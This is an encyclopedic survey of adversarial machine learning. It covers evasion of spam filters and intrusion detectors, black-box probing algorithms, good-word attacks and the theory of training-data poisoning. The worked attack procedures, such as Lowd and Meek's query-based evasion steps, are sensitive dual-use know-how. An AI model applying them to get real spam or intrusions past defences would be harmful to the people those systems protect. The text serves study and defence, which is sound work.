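# Adversarial attacks on machine learning, from spam filters to driving perception

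## Adversarial inputs: the basic terms

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a spammer adds a few innocent words to an advertisement, and the mail filter lets it through. A researcher changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a program that had recognised the animal now names a different one. "Adversarial example" means the same thing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sets out the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for inputs to models already trained and in use. They count more than 11,000 papers published between 2021 and July 2024 in the wider field, which studies every kind of attack on learned models.

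### From features to a label

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, which are functions that take a description of an input and return one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The description is a list of numbers called features. For an email, the features might be a 1 for each word that occurs and a 0 for each word that does not. For a grey photograph, they might be the brightness of every pixel. The function computes a score from the features, and a simple rule turns the score into a label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until it correctly labels a large collection of examples whose labels people already know.

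The simplest case is the linear classifier. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In this made-up example, a spam filter uses only four words, with weights of +2.0 for "free", +1.5 for "prize", −0.5 for "lunch" and −3.0 for "meeting", and b is −1. A positive weight means the word counts towards spam. The filter labels a message spam when the score is above zero.

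| Words in the message | Sum | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | 2.0 + 1.5 − 1 | 2.5 | spam |
| free, prize, lunch | 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 | 2.0 | spam |
| free, prize, meeting | 2.0 + 1.5 − 3.0 − 1 | −0.5 | legitimate |

Adding the word "meeting" doesn't change the offer the recipient reads. It changes the filter's label because the filter only adds up the evidence for and against spam, so enough evidence on one side outweighs any evidence on the other.

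Working filters are larger but follow the same pattern. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe one called SpamBayes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It scores each word based on how often it appeared in spam and in ordinary mail, combines the scores as though they were independent, and compares the total with two thresholds to label the message "spam", "ham" (ordinary mail) or "unsure". They report that spammers typically attacked such filters by disguising words that looked like spam or by adding content that did not look like spam.

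### Boundary, gradient and distance

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. For the four-word filter, it is the set of points where f(x) = 0. A linear classifier's boundary is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more. Other classifiers have curved boundaries. An attacker alters an input to try to move it across the boundary.

The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights, here (2.0, 1.5, −0.5, −3.0), and is the same everywhere. A spammer who wants a lower score looks for the feature with the largest effect, which here is "meeting", a word the spammer can easily add. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe early attacks on linear spam filters that changed the words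 with the largest weights first, to change as few words as possible. Where the boundary curves, the gradient differs from place to place, so the attacker computes it, takes a small step, and computes it again.

An attacker with no limit on the changes could replace the whole input, which would prove nothing about the model. Researchers therefore measure how far the altered input lies from the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula. If v is the list of changes, one number per feature, then

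‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and each choice of p gives a different distance. ℓ1 and ℓ2 come straight from the formula, and ℓ∞ is what it approaches as p grows without limit. ℓ0 is a plain count that borrows the notation.

Take an image of four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The original is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6) and the altered version is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so the changes are (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

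| Distance | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 (Manhattan) | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ (Chebyshev) | the largest single change | 0.4 |

The names Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev follow *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The choice of distance affects how an attack changes an image. According to Biggio and Roli, limiting the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance leads to slight changes in all the pixels, which look like a faint blur, while limiting the ℓ1 distance leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper.

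The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A common budget for small colour images is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every colour value at once, each by up to 8 on its scale from 0 to 255.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches what a person would notice. In some settings, closeness does not matter: a malicious program's new version need not resemble the old one, as long as it still does its damage and gets past the detector. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the ℓp budgets as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though passing this test does not guarantee that it will withstand them.

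### Neural and non-neural classifiers

A neural network computes its scores in layers, and a deep network has many of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer takes the results as its input. Without the non-linear step, the network would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into one number per class, each between 0 and 1 and all summing to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the label.

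Everything else counts as non-neural. Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability. Naive Bayes, a close relative of the SpamBayes method, treats each word as separate evidence. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, or with a curved one if it compares inputs using a similarity function called a kernel. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and a random forest combines the votes of many trees.

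For an attacker, the useful division is between models whose scores change smoothly with the input and models whose scores jump. Gradient attacks need a smooth score, and Biggio and Roli put neural networks and many SVMs in that group. The scores of trees and forests jump, so gradients don't help, and the attacker needs a more complicated search or a second, smoother model to work from. Defeating a deep network with gradients therefore does not show whether its depth contributed.

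### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model without changing the model. Poisoning alters the training data. Against the four-word filter, a poisoner would send a lot of obvious spam containing the word "meeting". Once the filter retrained on that mail, the weight of "meeting" would rise from −3.0 towards zero or beyond, and real invitations would start going to the spam folder. Huang and colleagues call poisoning "causative" and attacks on a finished model "exploratory", and older papers use those terms throughout. A backdoor attack requires altering both the training data and a later input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and then shows the finished model the same pattern to trigger the error.

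A claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may try to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Often only one direction of error matters to the attacker. A malware author, for example, gains when a detector passes a malicious program but not when it blocks a harmless one.

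An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's internals and can compute its gradients, to black-box, where the attacker sees only outputs. A black-box attacker can still build a surrogate model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. If it also works on the target, the attack is said to transfer. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This rule comes from cryptography, where the designer keeps a replaceable key secret and treats the method as public.

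Capability is what the attacker can change and by how much. The spammer in the example can add words freely but cannot delete the offer. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign can change the sign but not the background, the weather or the camera angle.

Without such a statement, a defence is hard to test, since its author can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. Results also can't be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing the success rate of a targeted backdoor with that of a sticker that only degrades performance, because the two numbers measure different risks.

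### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Testers measure it by running the best attacks they have and counting the inputs the model still labels correctly, because there are far too many possible alterations within the budget to try them all. The result is an upper limit on the share of inputs the model would label correctly under every such alteration, since a better attack could find more errors.

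Weak attacks have therefore made many defences look good. *RobustBench* (2020) proposed using AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, as a standard test, along with an open invitation to break the listed models by other means. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of the clean images correctly and 0.0% of them under attack. The top model reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A lower-ranked defence kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under stronger attacks.

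The ordinary network and the leader differ by only about one percentage point in clean accuracy, but the comparison favors the leader, which is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with the ordinary models that RobustBench mostly leaves out, and found that the newest robust models have closed part of the gap in clean accuracy, but that it is still substantial, especially on harder image collections.

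### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with harm that nobody meant, and security deals with harm by an attacker. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that the receiver will notice if noise has garbled anything. The checksum is useless against a person who rewrites the message, because that person can compute a new one to match. To detect that kind of change, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

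The split between safety and security has shaped institutions as well as tools. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, note that governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. They also explain why the two fields estimate risk differently. Accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so past data help to predict them, but an attacker who controls the trigger may be able to cause a one-in-a-million fault every time.

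Not everyone separates attacks from accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020, edited by Pettersen Gould and Bieder) that intent hardly matters when the loss is the same. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have stopped the worm, just as it would have stopped an operator's honest mistake. Her argument is persuasive where a designer can add a barrier that keeps an error from causing harm. It is less useful for estimating how often the error will happen, because an attacker's choices have no natural frequency.

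Adversarial inputs are a problem for both security and safety. Altering a stop sign so that a car's camera software misreads it is a security breach, and any harm that results when the car drives into the junction is a safety failure. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks are worth studying even where no attacker is likely, because they can expose failures that random testing would probably miss. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it quickly. If a strong search finds no failure, that is good evidence that random changes within the range searched won't cause one either. But an error that only an optimiser can find may never occur on a real road, and the attack's success rate doesn't measure how often it would.

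Much of this vocabulary is older than the research that made the subject famous. Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers date the field from 2014, just after researchers discovered adversarial inputs for deep image networks, although work on tricking spam filters had appeared in 2004. The dispute also matters to engineers, who might escape the weakness by choosing another kind of model, unless every learned classifier shares it. The four-word filter fails without using a neural network, but its weights were invented to make it fail. Attacks on real filters are better evidence of whether the weakness existed before deep networks.

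## Evading spam filters, 2002–2005

Attackers were fooling automatic detectors before anyone had a general theory of how to do it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) attacked pH, a program that looks for break-ins by monitoring the requests other software makes to the operating system, such as opening or writing to a file. During a training period, pH learns which runs of six consecutive requests are normal. Later it counts unfamiliar runs, and when they accumulate, it slows the software down and alerts the administrator.

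An intruder who has taken over a program can avoid the alarm by issuing only familiar runs of requests, which Wagner and Soto named a mimicry attack. Because pH did not check whether requests succeeded, the intruder could complete a familiar run with requests that had no effect, such as opening a file that does not exist. Wagner and Soto wrote a program to search for a sequence that would do the damage and also match pH's records. It found none for a ready-made attack on a file server, because no familiar run led to three of the attack's requests. After they rewrote the attack to do without those three, the program found a sequence of more than 130 requests, eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence matched pH's records completely, but Wagner and Soto did not build a working exploit.

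In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) made fake fingers from gelatine. They cast them in moulds made from impressions of live fingers or from processed images of prints left on glass. All 11 fingerprint readers they tried accepted the fakes at very high rates. Like a pH test, the readers measured only part of what separates the genuine from the fake, so an attacker had to reproduce only that part.

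### The tricks spammers used

Spammers were doing something similar on a much larger scale. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes an arms race in which every new filter prompted a new disguise. Early filters searched for telltale words, so spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or split words with formatting code that recipients couldn't see. Filter writers began removing the extra punctuation and code and treating them as signs of spam. As filters that weighed every word in a message became more common, spammers started adding ordinary English to their messages. Some put their text in images, which word filters could not read. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, lists a 2006 paper by Fumera on filtering spam by the text inside its images.

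Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004, and found tricks in about 80% of them. One favourite was "invisible ink", a friendly note in white letters on a white background, which only the filter would read. The share of spam without tricks was growing, however, and he thought some spammers had realised that the tricks themselves made their messages recognisable as spam. Conference notes on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki (2004) report that the average spam message on Microsoft's Hotmail service used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 a year later.

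### A game between filter and spammer

At the time, engineers rebuilt the filter by hand when spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described the contest between spammer and filter as a two-player game to try to work out the spammer's next move in advance.

A message x is a list of features x₁, …, xₙ, and its true class y is + for spam or − for legitimate mail. The spammer can turn a spam message x into another message A(x), but cannot touch other people's legitimate mail. The filter then gives A(x) a label, C(A(x)). Each player has a table of payoffs that depend on the label and the truth. The spammer also pays W(x, A(x)), the total cost of the changes, since every change makes the message a worse advertisement. The filter pays Vᵢ for each feature it measures, which matters in a field like counter-terrorism but is close to zero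 for email. Each player tries to maximise an average over all messages:

Spammer: U_A = Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Filter: U_C = Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and in general the number of available strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They therefore settled for three moves: the filter trains as though no one were trying to evade it, the spammer finds the best reply, and the filter finds the best reply to that.

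### The cheapest disguise

The filter in the first move is naive Bayes, which computes the log-odds that a message is spam:

log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is. Each later term compares how often a feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The result is a linear classifier like the four-word filter, but its weights come from counting words in real mail instead of being invented.

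The payoffs set the threshold. Losing a legitimate message is much worse than seeing one more advertisement, so the filter should block a message only when its log-odds exceed

log [(U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)) / (U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+))]

where the first sign in each bracket is the filter's label and the second is the truth. Suppose a correct label earns 1, a missed spam message costs 1 and a wrongly blocked message costs 10. The fraction is then 11/2, so the filter blocks a message when it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. If a wrongly blocked message costs 1,000, the odds have to exceed 500 to 1.

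The gap is the amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the threshold, and the spammer has to close it as cheaply as possible. Let δ(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and 0 otherwise. Let the gain of a change be the amount by which it lowers the log-odds. The spammer's problem is then an integer program, an optimisation whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δ(i, v)

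subject to Σ gain(i, v) δ(i, v) ≥ gap(x), with at most one change per feature

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. If it costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original.

This made-up example uses four words. Half of all mail is spam, logarithms are to base 2, and wrongly blocking a message carries a penalty of 15, so the threshold is log₂(16/2) = 3. The words are rare, so their absence provides almost no evidence and the example ignores it.

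| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Log-odds | Possible change | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.5% | 4% | −3 | add | 3 | 3 |
| lunch | 1% | 2% | −1 | add | 1 | 3 |
| free | 8% | 1% | +3 | delete | 3 | 4 |
| prize | 6.4% | 0.4% | +4 | delete | 4 | 5 |

The spammer's message contains "free" and "prize", so its log-odds are 3 + 4 = 7 and the gap is 4. Adding "meeting" reduces the gap most per unit of cost, but only by 3 points, and any second change raises the total cost to at least 6. Deleting "prize" closes the whole gap at a cost of 5.

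With four words, anyone can check every combination. With thousands, that is hopeless, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general solution would also solve a long list of famously difficult problems. Dalvi and colleagues got round this by rounding the log-odds to whole numbers and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let B(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w with changes to the first i words only. The spammer either leaves word i alone or pays its cost cᵢ and collects its gain gᵢ:

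B(i, w) = the smaller of B(i−1, w) and B(i−1, w − gᵢ) + cᵢ

B is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if there are no words left to change. In the example, the table fills in like this:

| Words considered so far | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 3 | 3 | 3 | impossible |
| + lunch | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| + free | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| + prize | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The answer, 5, is in the bottom right corner. If a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer deletes "prize" for a net gain of 15. The new message has log-odds of 3, so the filter still estimates that it is eight times as likely to be spam as not. The filter delivers it anyway because blocking good mail is so much worse than delivering spam. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the gap and the number of possible changes, which is manageable for email.

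### A filter that expects the disguise

For the third move, Dalvi and colleagues changed one number in the filter. The spammer's changes don't affect legitimate mail or the overall amount of spam. They affect only the probability that a spam message looks like x′ when it arrives, which becomes

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose a message in the example contains "free" but none of the other three words. The plain filter calculates the odds of spam as 8 to 1, exactly the threshold, and delivers it. But some spam like this originally contained both "free" and "prize". Since "prize" appears in 6.4% of spam, there are about 68 such messages for every 1,000 that contained only "free" from the start. A filter that accounts for them calculates odds of about 8.5 to 1 and blocks the message.

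Listing every original would take far too long for a real email. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a message is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for any version of that original with some of the changes already made. The filter can therefore start with originals a single change away, and this approximation was accurate enough in their experiments.

The adversary-aware filter works only if spammers play optimally, as the theory assumes. In the example, an optimal spammer never sends "free" and "prize" together, because the message is easy to disguise. The filter therefore assigns that combination zero probability in spam, and it delivers the undisguised message, which the plain filter would have blocked.

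### The Ling-Spam test

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Each delivered spam message was worth 20 to the simulated spammer. In the first version, the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 per word, and in the second, at a cost of 0.1 per character. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, at a cost of 1 per word. This table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through at two penalties for blocking a legitimate message.

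| Spammer's changes | Naive Bayes, penalty 10 | Adversary-aware, penalty 10 | Naive Bayes, penalty 1,000 | Adversary-aware, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| up to 20 synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Adding twenty words to spam cut the share that naive Bayes caught from four-fifths to zero. The adversary-aware filter recovered all of the loss. Substituting words was a weaker attack because most words have few synonyms, but the adversary-aware filter also recovered less of the loss. On a second email collection, in which more than half the messages were spam, the attacks pushed the plain naive Bayes filter's average utility below zero.

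The aware filter also blocked less legitimate mail. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes wrongly blocked two messages and the aware filter blocked none, except in the synonym test, where it blocked one. This is because, as described above, legitimate messages that look like crude spam now get through, since the filter is built on the assumption that no spammer would send anything so crude. The missing entries in the table matter for the same reason, because they would have shown how well the aware filter catches undisguised spam.

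Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more than ten rounds, with the spammer adding words in each. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and used it to choose the next words. Neither player settled on a fixed strategy, and the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values. For example, "meeting" might be one of the best words to add in the first round. Spam then fills up with it, so in the next model it no longer counts as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer switches to other words, "meeting" disappears from spam, and one round later it is a good word to add again. The aware filter still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

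All of this assumes complete information. The spammer knows the filter's probability for every word, and the filter is given the spammer's cost for each change and the value of a delivered message. The 481 is therefore a worst case, showing what a spammer could do with a copy of the filter, not what real spammers could do without one. The assumption is a bigger problem for the defence, because the filter has to predict the spammer's changes. If it has the wrong costs, or the spammer is careless, it looks for the wrong disguises. Dalvi and colleagues argued that each side could at least roughly estimate the other's numbers, and left the effect of bad estimates to later work.

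### Attacking a filter from outside

In 2002, Paul Graham, a programmer who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, made a good case that spammers could never find the words they needed to get past a filter. To outweigh the incriminating words in a message, he wrote, a spammer needs words that are especially common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. He argued that these words differ from person to person and that the spammer has no way to learn them.

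In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming reviews the early tests of this claim, including his own on POPFile, a filter that learns from one user's mail. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then sent 10,000 copies to one user, each with different random words and a web bug, a hidden link that reports back when someone opens the message. From the reports he found a small set of words that reliably got a spam message delivered. Graham was right about guessing, but a spammer who gets feedback doesn't have to guess. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, since a mail program can defeat it by not loading remote images. Results also varied between filters. Wittel and Wu reported in 2004 that adding 50 common English words got spam past SpamBayes but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their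 test messages lacked most of the header information that filters rely on.

How much feedback does an attacker need? Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can send the filter any other message to see what happens. This is a black-box attack, a kind that researchers later used against neural networks too. The attacker wants the cheapest message that gets through, where the cost of a message x is its weighted distance from the ideal advertisement xᵃ:

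a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The attacker only needs to learn enough about the filter to find an easy way past it. Lowd and Meek count an attack as efficient if the number of test messages it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter's description.

For linear filters with continuous features, which can take any value, they gave an efficient attack that comes as close to the lowest possible cost as the attacker likes:

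1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the delivered one. At some point the label flips, which gives two messages on opposite sides of the boundary that differ in a single feature.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary.
3. From there, change each of the other features in turn and measure how far it has to move before the label flips. A feature with a large weight needs only a small move, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
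4. Return to the ideal advertisement and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the filter lets the message through.

Changing a single feature is enough because each unit of change to it always has the same effect, so changing a less efficient feature instead would only raise the cost. The final cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, where ε is a margin of error that the attacker chooses, not a perturbation budget. A smaller ε requires more test messages.

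Words are harder, because a word is either in the message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a particular word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so in practice an attacker may be unable to find the answer for a large filter. Without it, the attacker can still find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if every added or removed word counts equally. The attacker starts with a message that gets through and lists its differences from the ideal advertisement. The attacker then undoes any unnecessary difference, and replaces any two differences with one new one wherever the message still gets through, until neither step works any more. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful ones in the current message combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with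 it.

These guarantees depend on the filter being linear. Linear filters are fast and popular because they are simple, but their simplicity also makes them easy to probe. Lowd and Meek give a counterexample of a nonlinear filter that accepts exactly two messages. An attacker who knows the less desirable of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages.

They tried the word attack on two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (another name for logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled by hand. The simulated attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. The median disguise needed 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum. But finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against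 maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words reduced the number of test messages to 25,000 and 10,000, with only slightly longer disguises. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack could not begin because changing words in the body of the message was not enough to flip the label.

### How many good words it takes

A list of words that disguises most advertisements is far more useful to a spammer than a method that takes 100,000 test messages to disguise one. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words such a list must contain to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They used the same kinds of filter and the same Hotmail data.

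| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessed from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| took the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| searched for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them. Adding words far more common in ordinary writing than in spam did work, and anyone could find such words by comparing public collections of each. The figures in the first row somewhat overstate how well this method works, because they use the best source of words for each filter. That was news articles for naive Bayes and online discussions for maximum entropy, but a spammer without feedback would not know which to use. With the sources swapped, the attack needed 257 words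 against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy.

To find good words by testing, the attacker makes a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message delivered is a good one. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it lets the attacker reach 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

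These results only partly undermine Graham's argument. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all Hotmail users because they had too few labelled messages from each person to train separate ones. The same good words work against every user of a shared filter, and a spammer can test them by opening an account. Beating a filter trained on one person's mail reaches only that person, and the spammer needs something like Graham-Cumming's web bug to learn which messages got through.

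The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam when both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Yet an attacker who could test it needed only about a third as many words to get spam past it. Lowd and Meek traced this to the filters' word weights. On a scale where a total of −1 gets the typical blocked message through, the strongest good word scored −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. When they retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. So even a model that only added up word weights could become less robust to attack as it became more accurate on ordinary mail.

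Lowd and Meek doubted that a filter could defend itself by looking for lists of unrelated words, since a spammer can find real paragraphs full of good words. Making the filter's answers slightly random would only force the attacker to send more tests. Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked. When the simulated spammer added up to 100 words per message from a list of the best ones, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam than before and maximum entropy blocked almost none. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters returned to within about 1.5% of their original performance.

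That test used an old list of words against a retrained filter. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they assumed, and hoped, that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also requires the filter to learn from spammers' messages, which makes it vulnerable to poisoning.

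## Attack taxonomies, training-data attacks and robust learning, 1993–2012

Theorists were studying corrupted training data in the 1980s, well before anyone retrained a spam filter on mail from spammers. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) calculated how much corrupted data a learner can tolerate. They were concerned with errors from faulty teachers and unreliable equipment. Because broken hardware can corrupt data unpredictably, they assumed nothing about the errors and let an adversary choose them. This adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the examples and the learner's internal state.

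Let q be the error rate that the user wants to stay below on each class, and β the share of training examples that the adversary controls. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee success on every distribution of examples unless

β < q / (1 + q)

A learner can achieve an error rate below 10% only if the adversary controls less than 9.1% of the examples. For an error rate below 1%, the limit is 0.99%. The result holds under a very weak condition on the set of rules the learner chooses from.

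In the proof, an adversary makes two different rules produce the same training data. Suppose both rules treat "prize" as spam and "meeting" as legitimate mail. One rule also treats "invoice" as spam and "receipt" as legitimate, and the other does the reverse. The learner gets 110 messages labelled spam: 90 contain "prize", 10 contain "invoice" and 10 contain "receipt". The adversary added either the "invoice" messages or the "receipt" messages, but the learner can't tell which. The legitimate mail is just as ambiguous, with 90 "meeting" messages and 10 for each disputed word. More mail in the same proportions doesn't help, and a filter that guesses wrong about either word misclassifies 10% of a class.

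Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can come close to this limit. If the set of possible rules is finite and β is below q/4, a learner succeeds by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although the search may take impractically long. Learners that see only one class can be much more fragile. For rules that join n yes-or-no features with "and", a learner trained only on positive examples tolerates a β of less than q/(n − 1). With 101 features and a 10% error target, that is 0.1% of the data.

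Random errors are much less harmful than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when random mistakes affect fewer than half the labels, but that under several kinds of adversarial error, the share of bad examples roughly sets a floor on the error rate.

### Eight kinds of attack

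Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks by three properties. A causative attack influences the training data, and an exploratory attack does not. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A targeted attack concerns a particular input or a small set of them, and an indiscriminate attack works with any of a broad class. In a later paper, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated all eight combinations with a spam filter:

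| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | train the filter to accept one planned advertisement | train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | train the filter to accept any one of several versions of an advertisement | train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | disguise one chosen advertisement | forge one person's address on spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury that person's mail |
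| Exploratory, indiscriminate | try many advertisements and send whichever gets through | do the same to many people in an organisation |

The example for the first cell is a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so it learns from the first message to accept the second.

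The mimicry attacks on pH and the good-word attacks on spam filters belong in the exploratory integrity cells. Other researchers had attacked the training of network defences. Newsome, Karp and Song added an irrelevant feature to every malicious sample used to train a detector called Polygraph, then left that feature out of the real attack. Chung and Mok caused Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking computer worms, to block legitimate traffic. The exploratory availability cells were nearly empty, and the example in the table does not fool the filter. Barreno and colleagues suspected that attackers who only want to disrupt a service have easier ways to do it.

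The 2006 paper also calculated the price of one poisoning attack. The target is a detector that accepts any point within a distance R of the average of its training data, and then retrains on the points it accepted. To get a distant intrusion accepted, the attacker adds points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the intrusion. If the detector already has n points, one more at the edge moves the average by R/(n + 1), so each step is smaller than the last. Moving it by D times R, starting from N points, takes at least

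N × (exp(D) − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 points at the start, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the average by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. This is the price even if the attacker supplies all the new data. By 2011, Huang and colleagues were calling adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study".

### Poisoning SpamBayes with a dictionary

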